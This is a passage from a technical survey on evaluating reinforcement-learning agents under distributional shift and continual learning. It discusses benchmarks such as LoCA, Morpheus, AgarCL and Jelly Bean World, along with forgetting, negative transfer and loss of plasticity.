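Removing one of the cheetah's legs changes how its body moves, takes away the observations of that leg, and leaves some of the agent's outputs with no effect. If performance falls, it is hard to tell which of these changes the agent failed to handle.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* separates five components that can change independently. In Health Gathering they might look like this:

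| Component | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Initial states | The player starts in a corner instead of the centre |
| Observation mechanism | The walls have new textures |
| Policy implementation | The game sometimes ignores the agent's chosen button |
| Transition dynamics | The acid burns twice as fast |
| Reward mechanism | The agent earns points for reaching the far wall |

The study's grid-world experiments altered the components under controlled conditions and compared DQN, A2C and PPO. The ranking depended on which component changed, and no algorithm was best in every case. Robustness to new textures, for instance, is not evidence of robustness to new dynamics. None of the earlier studies in the framework's sample tested a change in the observation mechanism or in policy implementation. CRLMaze fills the first gap by changing only the appearance of its maze.

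The components are harder to separate in practice than in the table. The slippery floor in the four-room task replaces the agent's chosen action with another. Chua and colleagues treat this as a change in dynamics, but it could equally be a change in policy implementation. The agent can't tell the two apart, because in both cases the same choice leads to a different mix of results.

The framework compares agents using one shift adaptation score, which combines performance before and after a change, final performance, recovery time and the amount recovered. As with any combined score, two agents can get similar values for different reasons.

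Even a change in a single parameter can give very different results depending on its direction. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026), researchers trained agents to balance a pole under the gravity of Mars, then Jupiter, then Earth, and then tested them under Mars and Jupiter gravity.

| Agent | Return at the end of Jupiter training | Kept on Jupiter | Kept on Mars |
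|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 498 | 4.3% | 101.1% |
| SAC | 493 | 10.5% | 100.1% |
| DQN | 404 | 19.9% | 98.7% |
| The study's method | 468 | 98.6% | 103.2% |

The usual algorithms lost almost all their skill on Jupiter and none on Mars, although they had trained on Mars before Jupiter. Gravity is weaker on Mars than on Earth and much stronger on Jupiter, so a policy learned on Earth probably has enough time to react to a falling pole on Mars but not on Jupiter. PPO took a median of 47,743 steps to solve Jupiter for the first time and 5,000 to solve Earth afterwards, which fits this explanation. If the sequence had ended on Jupiter, the same agents might have shown little forgetting. The score therefore depends on the order of the conditions as well as on the agents' ability to remember.

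### A local change of reward

The Local Change Adaptation test, or LoCA, changes the reward in one place and measures whether the agent adjusts its behaviour everywhere else. Researchers developed it from experiments with rodents and humans that distinguish learning by habit from planning with a mental model. A model-based agent learns to predict what its actions will lead to, so it should be able to work out how a change affects places it hasn't visited since. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced the test because faster learning on a single task can have many causes besides model-based learning.

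Suppose a maze has two exits, T1 and T2, and the agent earns 4 points for leaving through T1 and 2 for leaving through T2. It trains throughout the maze until it reliably heads for T1. The reward at T1 then drops to 1, but the agent now gets experience only near T1. Researchers test it from elsewhere in the maze, where the best policy is now to go to T2. An agent that only adjusts its estimates for the places it visits will still head for T1 from distant corners, while an agent with a good model should replan from all of them.

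The score for the original three-phase version is the LoCA regret, which is how far performance falls short of optimal in the third phase, when the agent trains throughout the maze again. A regret of 0 means that the agent chose the better exit from the start of that phase. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) notes that this result depends on choices such as where the test episodes begin and how much time the agent has to reach T2. In a random environment, even an adaptive agent may not reach 0. A regret above 0 shows that an agent did not adapt fully, but gives little information about how good its model is.

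The test also requires agents that can learn a near-optimal policy before the change. *The LoCA Regret* argues that this is a minor restriction, because adaptation speed is not the main concern for an agent that can't solve the task. A simple domain is enough for the same reason.

The 2020 work found that MuZero, a planning algorithm with strong results in games, fell short of ideal model-based behaviour. The 2022 study found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn world models from images, also adapted poorly. All three agents have a model, so the problem lies in how they update and use it.

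One cause is the replay buffer. Suppose it holds 100,000 samples, of which 5,000 come from around T1, and new samples from there record the exit's reward as often as old ones did. After 5,000 new samples, a buffer that deletes its oldest entries still contains about 4,750 old samples from around T1. The average recorded reward is about 2.5, so T1 still looks better than T2. Training for longer fixes this estimate, but after 100,000 steps the buffer contains nothing from the rest of the maze, and the model is likely to forget those areas.

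*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) solves both problems by deleting old samples only when they are close to new ones. In the example, 5,000 new samples would replace all the outdated records around T1 and leave the other 95,000 in place. The study used a simpler, two-phase version of LoCA, tested agents during the second phase and gave them no signal of the change. With the modified buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a deep version of the classic planning method Dyna could all adapt. Like value decay, the method discards information selectively, but value decay discards estimates for places the agent has stopped visiting, while local forgetting keeps the samples from those places. Keeping them is correct in LoCA, where the rest of the maze is unchanged, but would be a mistake in the worn-out MountainCar.

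### Language-model agents in a changing warehouse

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language-model agents. Skyfall AI, which develops automated business software, released Morpheus, a simulated business that runs without task labels or frequent resets and starts with inbound and outbound warehouse operations. According to gmagazine, the simulator introduces 11 types of failure, such as missing data, at rates between 5% and 30% while agents carry out business operations. A separate program changes the failure rate and the level of demand at fixed times that do not coincide with the agent's training updates, so the agent can't use the updates to tell when a change will occur.

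The reward combines failures, cost and throughput:

$$r = -0.5 \times \text{total severity of failures} + 0.25 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{actual cost}}{\text{planned cost}}\right) + 0.25 \times \frac{\text{units handled}}{\text{capacity}}$$

Before weighting them, the simulator limits the cost term to between −1 and 1 and the throughput term to between 0 and 1. The evaluation reports reward in each configuration, adaptation speed, forgetting, recovery time, stability and the gap to the upper bound. Adaptation speed is the number of steps until the running average reward reaches 0.25, which is half the upper bound of 0.50.

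To reach the target of 0.50, an agent would have to run at full capacity without failures and spend nothing. If it spent exactly the planned amount instead, it would earn 0.25, and one failure of severity 0.5 would then bring its reward down to 0. Since even the lightest setting introduces failures, good agents may never reach the target in some configurations.

All runs started from the same Qwen3-14B model, which the researchers had trained on recordings of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro performing the work. They then continued training with PPO, either alone or combined with EWC, hindsight replay or a latent context model. Hindsight replay learns from past attempts as if the result had been the goal. A latent context model infers the hidden condition from recent experience. Task 1 is allocating resources, and task 2 is scheduling, where the effects of a decision appear only after a delay.

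| Method | Outbound, task 1 | Outbound, task 2 | Inbound, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fails | Adapts only early | Baseline reward |
| Hindsight replay | Middling reward | Best reward | Best reward |
| EWC | Best reward | Best adaptation | Lowest reward |
| Latent context model | Fastest adaptation | No advantage | Best adaptation |

PPO and hindsight replay usually adapted to the first configuration but not to later ones. Hindsight replay still earned the most on task 2, so high total reward did not require repeated adaptation. The average gap to the upper bound was near 1.0 for every method. If the gap is a share of the bound, the agents earned almost nothing, and if it is a plain difference, their reward was about −0.5. The ranking therefore compares methods that all performed badly. Part of the gap comes from the upper bound itself, but how much is unknown without a result from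 a well-run warehouse.

### Findings that hold across schedules

*EvoHarnessBench* (2026) changes a language-model agent's tools, its stored skills or the helper agents available to it. Forgetting was at most 5.3% when tools changed and 4.0% when skills changed, but reached 34.7% when helper agents changed. The best adaptation methods improved performance by 27.8% for tools, 27.5% for skills and 110.2% for helper agents. Some of these methods retained earlier tasks better but did worse on new ones. The same separation between learning new tasks and retaining old ones appeared in Continual World, which uses robot arms and announced switches, and in grid worlds, so it does not seem to depend on a particular schedule.

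Better scores after later changes are weaker evidence that agents are learning to adapt. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested 20 language models in 18 environments with 26 changes. In environments with two changes, the average score on the first four affected tasks rose from 55.94 after the first change to 62.15 after the second. With three changes, it rose from 68.62 to 70.50 and then 72.53. The tasks and the changes also differed, which may explain some of the rise. To control for difficulty, the study subtracted the score of the same model without access to its earlier experience. In environments with a single change, this advantage did not consistently grow when the change came later. The immediate loss in score also depended on the kind of change, and was largest, at 40.33 points, for changes involving resources.

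The ranking of individual methods varies with the task and the kind of change. EWC earned the most reward on one Morpheus task and the least on another. PPO was hard to beat when an engine permanently lost power, because it quickly stopped relying on old experience, but under changing gravity it kept only 4.3% of its score on Jupiter.

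## Worlds that never reset

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decide what changes and when, and divide the agent's life into episodes. In *The Cell Must Go On*, Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2026) object to both practices. A scheduled task switch does not depend on the agent's behaviour, so it represents only abrupt changes from outside. Such changes happen, as when a robot loses a limb, but many real environments change gradually, and partly because of what the agent does.

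Meinert and colleagues point out that resetting the world between episodes can refill exhausted resources, undo the agent's changes and move it out of a bad position, so the agent never faces the long-term consequences of its mistakes. If nobody tells the agent about the reset, a world with stable rules can also look inconsistent, because used-up resources reappear for no visible reason.

### The big world hypothesis

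Researchers who want to avoid scheduled tasks often appeal to the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed presented in a talk at the University of Alberta in March 2023 and published with Richard Sutton in 2024. According to a summary by Amii (2023), an AI research institute in Alberta, the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data. Faster computers do not necessarily close the gap, because they also let an agent sense the world in more detail. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) describes the consequence for learning as a shift from memorising the world to tracking it.

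Suppose a maze has a red half, where the medkit is always behind the left-hand door, and a blue half, where it is always behind the right-hand door. An agent that can't see colour and can store only one habit makes 1,000 choices in each half before crossing to the other. Any fixed habit finds the medkit half the time. An agent that changes its habit after ten failures in a row finds it 99% of the time, although nothing in the maze changes. An agent that could see the colours and store both habits would need only one fixed policy.

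### Two attempts to make it exact

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, propose two criteria for a simulated big world. One is that extra capacity must always help substantially. They define capacity $c$ as the amount of information about its past that an agent can store, and $\mathcal{L}(c)$ as the lowest average prediction error that any agent with this capacity can achieve. The environment meets the criterion if, for some $k > 0$,

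$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \Theta\left(\frac{1}{c^k}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means that the two sides are proportional, up to constant factors. With $k = 1$, ten times the capacity cuts the error to about a tenth, however large the agent already is. On existing benchmarks, the gains from extra capacity shrink much faster.

The other criterion is that the best agent with finite capacity must never stop learning:

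$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \; \mathbb{I}(X_{t+1}; U_{t+1} \mid U_t) > 0$$

Here $X_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $U_t$ is what the agent has stored at time $t$, and $\mathbb{I}$ measures how much information two quantities share. The condition means that new observations keep changing what the agent stores.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that an agent's average error splits into two parts. Forgetting is the loss of stored information that would have helped to predict the future. Implasticity is the failure to take in such information from a new observation. Unlike the scores from the train-then-test matrix, both count only information that helps to predict the future. Forgetting the original wall textures of Health Gathering therefore doesn't add to an agent's error if they never return.

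The demonstration uses Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on itself and its two neighbours. With an infinite row, this rule can run any computer program. The agent observed 16 of 32 cells and predicted them up to 16 steps ahead. At the longer horizons, doubling the size of the network roughly halved the error. But the world had only 32 cells, the researchers restarted it from a new pattern every 100 steps, and the agent made predictions but never acted. A large enough agent could in principle learn this 32-cell version completely.

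Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, criticise explicit limits on an agent's capacity. They argue that an information limit is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases, and that a cap makes it less useful to scale agents up, even though scaling has been a major source of progress in machine learning. They instead place the agent inside its environment. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, which has an infinite grid of cells and can run any program, an agent would be a finite pattern of cells and so always smaller than its world.

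They then propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity:

$$\mathbb{I}_T = \mathbb{K}(\text{future}) - \mathbb{K}(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

$\mathbb{K}$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's next $T$ observations and actions, with or without access to its past ones. An agent that repeats one action scores close to zero because its future is simple, and one that acts at random scores close to zero because its past doesn't help to predict its future. No program can compute $\mathbb{K}$ in general, so it is approximated by subtracting the prediction errors of a predictor that keeps learning from those of one frozen at its current weights.

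Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing this goal is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because a predictor that stops learning makes the same errors as its frozen copy and scores zero. The theorem does not show that an agent pursuing an ordinary reward, such as points in Health Gathering, must keep learning. The researchers speculate that sustained interactivity indicates an ability to learn other behaviours.

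In another test, the agent observed only its own actions. A deep network with the usual nonlinear units (ReLUs) failed to sustain interactivity. A deep linear network succeeded, and adding layers improved it a lot. This fits other evidence that ordinary networks lose plasticity, but a linear network can compute only linear functions, so it would be a poor choice for playing a game from images.

### When a fixed policy is enough

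The hypothesis does not cover every problem. Behdin and colleagues give the example of checkers, which a program has provably solved, so further learning could not improve its results. Their argument for continual learning applies to systems that lack the capacity, time or data to reach the best policy and that still receive a reward signal after deployment.

One of their cases is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers update the model on new user feedback in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. The tool then made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This is good evidence that learning from users improves the tool, but not that the world exceeds the model's capacity, since the earlier model may have lacked feedback rather than capacity.

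*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the competing platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different models' internal representations are converging on a shared model of reality. If so, an agent trained in a sufficiently rich simulation should work in the real world without further learning. Under the big world hypothesis, the agent will always have to choose what to remember and what to forget.

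Even in a big world, an agent can adapt without changing its weights. The agent in the two-colour maze, for example, could run its switching rule in a network with memory and fixed weights. The big world hypothesis is therefore a stronger argument for adaptation in general than for endless training.

### Jelly Bean World

*Jelly Bean World* (2020) introduced a test environment for never-ending learning. The agent moves through a two-dimensional grid full of items to collect or avoid, and the program generates new territory as the agent explores, so the world has no edge.

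*Lifetime Tuning Is Incompatible with Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a widely used version in which the agent sees an 11 × 11 patch of coloured squares around itself. The world never resets, but the value of some items alternates between −1 and 2 points every 150,000 steps. Other items always give 0.1 points. A fixed policy that collects all the alternating items earns an average of 0.5 points for each, so it does fairly well without adapting. An agent that skips them while their value is negative earns 2 points for each one it collects. Mohamed and colleagues consider the world's dynamics simple and its changes limited.

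### AgarCL

Mohamed and colleagues built AgarCL from the online game Agar.io. The player controls a round cell in a closed arena. The cell grows by eating food pellets, which add one unit of mass each, and by absorbing smaller cells, which add their full mass. Larger cells can absorb it. The arena also contains viruses, which break some cells into pieces. Hand-written bots control the opponents.

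The agent's reward at each step is its change in mass. The agent starts at mass 25 and loses 0.2% of its mass every second, so it has to keep eating. When a larger cell absorbs the agent, the agent starts again at 25, but the arena does not reset and the larger cell keeps the mass it gained.

The game's rules stay fixed, but their effects depend on the agent's mass. A cell's speed is

$$v = \frac{100}{\text{mass}^{0.439}}$$

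| Mass | Speed | Mass lost per second |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24.3 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 13.2 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 2 |

A cell of mass 1,000 moves at a fifth of its starting speed and has to eat two pellets a second to keep its size. It can no longer catch small opponents by chasing them, but it can split in two and launch one half at them. The view zooms out as the cell grows, so a pellet takes up fewer pixels. The agent's success changes both the results of its actions and the images it receives. If the state includes the position and mass of every cell, the game is stationary, and one large policy could in principle cover all sizes.

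The agent receives a 128 × 128 pixel image with four separate channels for pellets, viruses, opponents and the agent itself, so the network does not have to learn to tell a virus from an opponent. This input is more like a set of segmentation masks than the colour image that a ViZDoom agent receives.

At each decision, the agent chooses a cursor position, which sets its direction, and may also split or eject some mass. The game adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the cursor position, which ranges from −1 to 1. Taken literally, this means an agent steering fully right would move left about 16% of the time.

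The full game has 8 bots, 10 viruses and 500 pellets, which the program replenishes every 600 ticks, or 10 seconds. Mohamed and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and SAC for 160 million frames each, about a month of play at normal speed, and averaged the results over 10 runs. They took the algorithms' settings from a shorter mini-game because a game that never ends has no natural period for tuning. None of the three learned an effective policy, whereas an expert player the researchers recorded overtook every opponent within 5,000 steps.

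### Testing whether the environment needs continual learning

An agent can score poorly in AgarCL because the game is hard to explore, so a low score does not show that the game requires continual learning. Mohamed and colleagues therefore tested whether an agent that kept learning did better than one that stopped. To make the game learnable, they raised the number of pellets to 1,024 and replenished pellets and viruses every 120 ticks. They used PPO, which had done best across several configurations.

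The researchers froze copies of the PPO agent after 32 million and 48 million steps and let them keep playing. Both did well at first, but their performance eventually collapsed. With four bots instead of eight, PPO learned to collect pellets and avoid opponents, and freezing it did not cause the same decline. The game can therefore require continued learning with eight opponents but not with four, at least for this algorithm and network.

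Other benchmarks would benefit from the same check. If a frozen policy keeps up with a learning one, the benchmark may still be a good test of exploration or perception, but its scores are weak evidence of adaptation. Changing one setting can change the result, so researchers need to repeat the check for each configuration.

The collapse shows only that the two frozen policies performed poorly in later situations, whereas Abel and colleagues' definition of a continual problem requires every fixed policy to fail. A fixed policy with a larger network, longer training or a better memory might have kept performing well. Even when PPO kept training, its performance in this easier setting began to drop before 100 million frames.

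### What the plasticity methods and mini-games added

Mohamed and colleagues investigated why PPO declined by adding three methods that help networks keep learning. Shrink and Perturb scales the weights down and adds noise, ReDo reinitialises units that have become inactive, and Continual Backpropagation regularly replaces units that contribute little. They left out EWC and MAS, which need task boundaries.

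The decline did not appear with any of the three methods, and average performance tended to be higher, though it varied widely between runs. Loss of plasticity may therefore explain part of PPO's decline, but the researchers did not test this directly. None of the methods performed well, and there was little sign of learning in the setting with 500 pellets. The researchers conclude that exploration and the long delay between actions and their results are probably the main obstacles.

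The mini-games isolate parts of the full game, and the researchers tuned each algorithm separately for each mini-game. The six simplest contain only pellets, either on a square path or scattered around the arena. The researchers first ran these as episodes with a fixed starting point, then without resets.

| Pellets | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|
| On a path, no loss of mass | All three algorithms match a human player | No agent succeeds |
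| On a path, with loss of mass | About half the human score | No agent succeeds |
| Scattered | Harder; with loss of mass, only PPO learns a useful policy | Better than on the path; PPO most reliable |

The pellet path was the easiest game with resets but impossible without them. An agent that lost sight of the path had to find it again by itself, whereas a reset would have put it back at the start. Scattered pellets are nearly always in view, so straying matters less, but halving their number still reduced performance sharply. The agents' failure on the path is better evidence of how well they explore than of how well they adapt.

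Other results in *The Cell Must Go On* also suggest that the agents' difficulties come from something other than plasticity loss. Adding a recurrent memory to PPO brought no consistent improvement. An agent sharing the arena with a single bot never reliably learned to outgrow and absorb it, even when the bot did not chase the agent. No agent learned to use viruses to break up a larger opponent.

### Ten desiderata and a proposed world

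Meinert and colleagues set out ten desiderata, or desirable properties, for continual reinforcement learning. They call the list opinionated and don't claim that every continual agent must satisfy it. They group the properties by the evidence each one requires:

- **Conditions of the test.** The agent receives no task labels or boundaries, lives one life without resets and learns throughout it.
- **Evidence from behaviour.** The agent keeps old abilities while learning new ones, remembers information for a long time and links delayed results to their causes. It learns useful things before any reward depends on them, predicts the consequences of its actions, weighs competing outcomes and coordinates overlapping plans.
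- **Evidence from inside the system.** The agent works within fixed limits on memory and computation, uses more computation on harder problems and controls what it senses.

They then rated 19 benchmarks on the first two groups. Benchmarks built from fixed task sequences, including Continual World, CORA and COOM, measure forgetting and transfer but still use resets. A Jelly Bean World experiment with unannounced reward swaps meets all three test conditions, but it scores only the rate of reward, which does not separate old skills from newly learned ones. AgarCL runs without scheduled tasks, but a total score in its full game is hard to attribute to any one ability. None of the benchmarks covers the weighing of outcomes more than partially, and none tests all the behavioural properties in one agent under the required conditions.

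Meinert and colleagues propose a small world to narrow this gap, based on the design of Jelly Bean World. The agent must maintain two resources, satiety and hydration, which start at 100 and fall by 0.1 per tick. For each resource below zero, the agent loses points equal to the deficit on every tick. It earns up to 1 point per tick for standing in bright light, which moves slowly across the grid in bands.

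Beans come in four flavours. Satiety beans add 3 to satiety, hydration beans add 10 to hydration, and bitter beans subtract 10 points. Salty beans add 10 to satiety but reduce hydration by 10 ten ticks later, so the agent does best to pick up a hydration bean first. It can carry only one bean and has to remember its flavour, because the game shows only whether it is carrying one.

Eaten beans never grow back, so the agent has to keep moving into new regions, where the same flavours may have different colours. The timing of these changes depends on where the agent goes, not on a schedule, and the old colours return if it goes back.

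In the first 1,000 ticks or so, neither resource has to fall below zero, so satiety and hydration beans have no effect on reward. An agent that notices what the beans do can use that knowledge in a later shortage. This tests both memory and learning without reward, and Meinert and colleagues concede that the test cannot separate the two. The world also doesn't directly test whether an agent revises its model when the rules change.

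So far there are no results for any agent. People can play the game online, but the researchers leave the evaluation software, the calibration of the test and the comparison of agents to future work. It is therefore unknown how difficult the world is and whether a frozen policy would do well in it.

### Finding out why an agent failed

Persistent worlds are more realistic because the agent's mistakes stay with it and its own progress changes what it faces. But the train-then-test matrix needs a list of tasks, so researchers can't use it to measure forgetting or transfer in AgarCL. They are mostly left with total reward and comparisons with frozen copies of the agent. Runs are also long, and a single SAC run in the full game takes more than seven days.

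Total reward combines the effects of every ability the agent needs. Meinert and colleagues note that a high score does not show which abilities produced it, and that a low score is just as hard to explain without controlled variations. When every algorithm fails, as in the full game of AgarCL, the scores can't rank the methods. Scores are even harder to interpret in richer games. NetHack relies heavily on language and prior knowledge, and many successful Minecraft agents learn from human demonstrations, so Mohamed and colleagues warn that such games may hide the difficulties specific to continual learning.

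The most informative results from AgarCL came from changing one feature of a world that agents could already learn. Cutting the number of opponents from eight to four showed when continued learning mattered, and removing the resets showed how much agents had relied on them. Researchers could make similar changes in ViZDoom, where a scenario's script controls what happens when the player dies. In Health Gathering, for example, the player could respawn in the same room with only the medkits left over from the previous life.

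## Comparisons with retrained, reset and frozen agents

The frozen copies in AgarCL tested whether an agent needed to keep learning, but not whether the experienced agent was any better than a new one trained on the later situations.

### What each comparison can answer

| Compare the agent with | Question it answers | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen policy | Is adaptation needed? | Freezing a policy that never played well |
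| Fine-tuning | Does the special method help? | Assuming that fine-tuning beats starting again |
| Retraining from scratch | Is old knowledge worth keeping? | Leaving out what retraining costs |
| Joint training on all conditions | What does learning in sequence cost? | Treating the result as an upper limit |
| An agent told of each change | What does detecting changes cost? | Ignoring what the agent does with the signal |

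A learner can easily beat a frozen policy trained under only one condition. Robotics researchers often use domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and lighting at random in simulation, so that one fixed policy copes with many conditions. If such a policy does as well as the learner, training under varied conditions beforehand would have made continued learning unnecessary.

A comparison should include both a fine-tuned agent and one retrained from scratch. Suppose a fine-tuned agent scores 0.4 on a new task, a continual-learning method scores 0.6 and a fresh network scores 0.8. The method improves on fine-tuning, but anyone who cares only about the new task would do better to train a fresh network. Without the fresh network in the comparison, the method would look like a success.

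Joint training requires every condition in advance, so it can't be used for changes that have yet to happen. It is not a reliable upper limit either, since PackNet outscored it on Continual World. Caccia, Mueller and colleagues, in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call such references "soft upper bounds". Their agent, which combined a recurrent memory with stored experience and received no task labels, sometimes matched or beat both joint training and agents that knew the task.

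An agent that is told of each change is a fair reference for judging change detection only if it responds sensibly. In CRLMaze, the change signal switched on a penalty that protected old weights, and this helped on average. If the signal instead triggered a full reset, an agent that ignored small changes might do better than one told of every change.

### Charging for retraining

Retraining uses new data from the environment, takes computing time, and loses reward while the new network still performs poorly. Studies that report only final scores leave out these drawbacks.

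Suppose an environment changes every 500,000 steps. One agent keeps training through each change. Its score drops to 0.5, rises linearly to 0.7 over 200,000 steps and stays there. The other agent starts with a new network after each change. Its score rises from 0 to 0.9 over 400,000 steps and stays there. The table compares four ways of scoring the two agents.

| What the researcher counts | Continued agent | Retrained agent |
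|---|---|---|
| Score just before the next change | 0.70 | **0.90** |
| Average reward, with retraining done on the job | **0.66** | 0.54 |
| Average reward, with retraining done in a simulator | 0.66 | **0.82** |
| The same, minus 0.25 points per simulated step | **0.66** | 0.62 |

In the third row, the old policy is assumed to keep performing at 0.5 while the new network trains, which is assumed to take as long as 100,000 live steps. The fourth row also includes a penalty for each of the 400,000 simulated steps. If that penalty is more than 0.2 points per step, the continued agent scores higher.

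If the agent retrains during deployment, the new network outperforms the continued one only when changes are more than 800,000 steps apart. The length of the experiment can also decide which agent scores higher. If every change lowered the continued agent's average by a further 0.02, the agent that retrains during deployment would catch up after six changes. An experiment with three changes would then favour the continued agent, even though the retrained one would do better over a long deployment.

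The computation needed to retrain on all the data so far grows quickly with the number of tasks. With ten tasks of a million steps each, learning them in sequence takes 10 million training steps, while retraining on everything after each task takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 million.

How much data retraining needs depends on where it starts. Behdin and colleagues cite a robot-grasping system that needed 5,000 real-world samples instead of 580,000 because it had first learned in simulation. A fair comparison should therefore include retraining from a general pretrained agent as well as from random weights.

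When an agent interacts with people, data can be the main constraint. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* describes health apps in which an algorithm decides whether to send a notification, based on measurements such as heart rate and reported stress. Poorly chosen messages can make people delete the app, so a new network that explores at random could lose the users it needs to learn from.

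### Negative transfer

A fresh network sometimes learns a task better than one already trained on other tasks, even with no limit on retraining. Researchers call this negative transfer. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* that it is common and that remedies for loss of plasticity do not fix it. Most of the figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Reset & Distill* (2024).

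The first experiment used three robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, which also supplies the tasks in Continual World. The arm had to sweep an object into a hole, then push an object around a wall, then close a window. When trained from scratch, SAC and PPO both learned the second and third tasks almost perfectly within 3 million steps. After 3 million steps of sweeping, both algorithms completely failed to learn the pushing task, although their weights were free to change. They then did much better at closing the window.

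If the networks had lost their general ability to learn, they should have failed the third task too. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the failure depends on which task came before. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because closing a window may simply be easier for a damaged network to learn. Inside the networks, many inactive units and less varied features pointed to loss of plasticity, but two other indicators pointed the other way. Four published remedies for plasticity loss, including ReDo, left success on the pushing task far below that of a fresh network.

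A larger experiment covered 24 tasks that a fresh network can master in 3 million steps. The researchers sorted the tasks into eight groups by the first word of their names and trained agents on one task followed by another. They ran 39 pairings with two algorithms and 10 random seeds each, for a total of 780 runs. Negative transfer was generally worse with PPO than with SAC. With SAC, the "plate" tasks rarely caused or suffered negative transfer. The "push" tasks did little harm when they came first but were hard to learn second, while the "sweep" tasks both caused and suffered negative transfer.

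### Resetting and distilling

Ahn and colleagues recount earlier work in which agents that learn from a replay buffer tend to overfit to their earliest experience, and in which resetting the network during a single task worked better than several other remedies. The agent recovers quickly after a reset because the buffer still holds its experience. In a sequence of tasks, the buffer cannot hold everything, so a plain reset erases the earlier skills.

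Reset & Distill (R&D) therefore uses two sets of networks. An online actor and critic learn each task from scratch, and the program resets them afterwards. A separate offline actor never practises. After each task it learns to copy the online actor's choices, a process called distillation, while rehearsing a small stored sample from every earlier task. Its loss on task $\tau$ is

$$\ell = \sum_{\text{current data}} \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\tau \,\|\, \pi_{\text{offline}}\right) + \sum_{\text{stored data}} \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{offline}} \,\|\, \pi_k\right)$$

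where $\pi_\tau$ is the policy that has just learned the current task, $\pi_k$ is the policy that learned an earlier task $k$, and KL measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ.

Ahn and colleagues compared R&D with other methods on long sequences of Meta-World tasks. They chose an easy sequence with very little negative transfer and a hard one with a lot, and also drew eight tasks at random. Transfer here is the success rate just after training on a task minus that of a fresh network. The table gives SAC results except where it names PPO.

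| Method | Transfer, easy | Transfer, random | Transfer, hard | Transfer, hard (PPO) | Forgetting, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| EWC | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.46 | −0.68 | 0.51 |
| ClonEx | −0.06 | −0.28 | −0.51 | −0.61 | 0.01 |
| R&D | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

ClonEx forgot as little as R&D, so its lower final success on the hard sequence came from failing to learn new tasks. Measuring only forgetting would not have shown this difference. EWC forgot as much as fine-tuning here, although it had forgotten almost nothing on Continual World.

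R&D's transfer is close to zero by design, because its online networks retain nothing from earlier tasks that could help or harm learning on a new one. Each task therefore requires full training from scratch. The trained actor must then generate new experience for distillation, because reusing the replay buffer gave worse results. On the easy sequence, R&D did no better than ClonEx.

The researchers also tested whether a fresh network could safely use what an old one had learned. Progress & Compress, an earlier method with a similar split between two networks, feeds the old network's features into the new one. With that connection, the agent struggled on the pushing task even after a reset, and it learned only when the researchers both reset the network and removed the connection. But in Kobanda and colleagues' mazes, which resembled each other far more than sweeping resembles pushing, progressive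 neural networks scored highest while using a similar kind of connection.

### Plasticity lost over long runs

Negative transfer can appear after a single earlier task, but loss of plasticity builds up over a long run, so detecting it takes a different experiment. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abbas and colleagues cycled agents through ten Atari games in a fixed order, switching games every 10, 20 or 50 million frames. The agents used DQN or Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Performance on each game fell over repeated cycles.

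This design controls for difficulty by comparing each game with itself. Some memory of a game should make later visits easier, so a decline is stronger evidence than it would be on a series of new games. The weight updates also shrank as training went on. The researchers proposed a different activation function, CReLU, which passes on both the positive and negative parts of each unit's input, so that a unit cannot be inactive for every input.

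The same study found no loss of plasticity when the agent went through ten modes of Freeway or ten modes of Space Invaders. The modes in each set are variations on one game, so the agent's earlier features probably stayed useful. COOM's plain SAC agent also kept its peak performance over repeated passes. So the length of training and the number of switches are not enough to predict loss of plasticity.

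In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), the forerunner of their 2024 *Nature* article, Dohare and colleagues studied a gradually changing task called Slippery Ant. A simulated four-legged robot learns to walk while the friction of the floor changes from time to time. Ordinary PPO got much worse as the changes accumulated.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few units at a time instead of the whole network. It keeps a running estimate of how useful each unit is and replaces the least useful ones with fresh units. A replacement rate sets how many units it replaces, and a maturity threshold protects new units until they have time to become useful. At a rate of one in 10,000 per update, a layer of 256 units would have one unit replaced about every 39 updates, so the network keeps most of what it has learned.

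PPO with continual backpropagation did best and stayed close to its initial performance, though it did not fully preserve plasticity. Two simpler remedies also performed much better than plain PPO: an L2 penalty on large weights, and Shrink and Perturb, which has also been tried on AgarCL. Dohare and colleagues called these reinforcement learning results preliminary. Comparing an agent's late performance with its early performance can mislead, because some friction levels may make walking harder. Training a fresh agent at each level would show how much of a decline comes from the friction itself.

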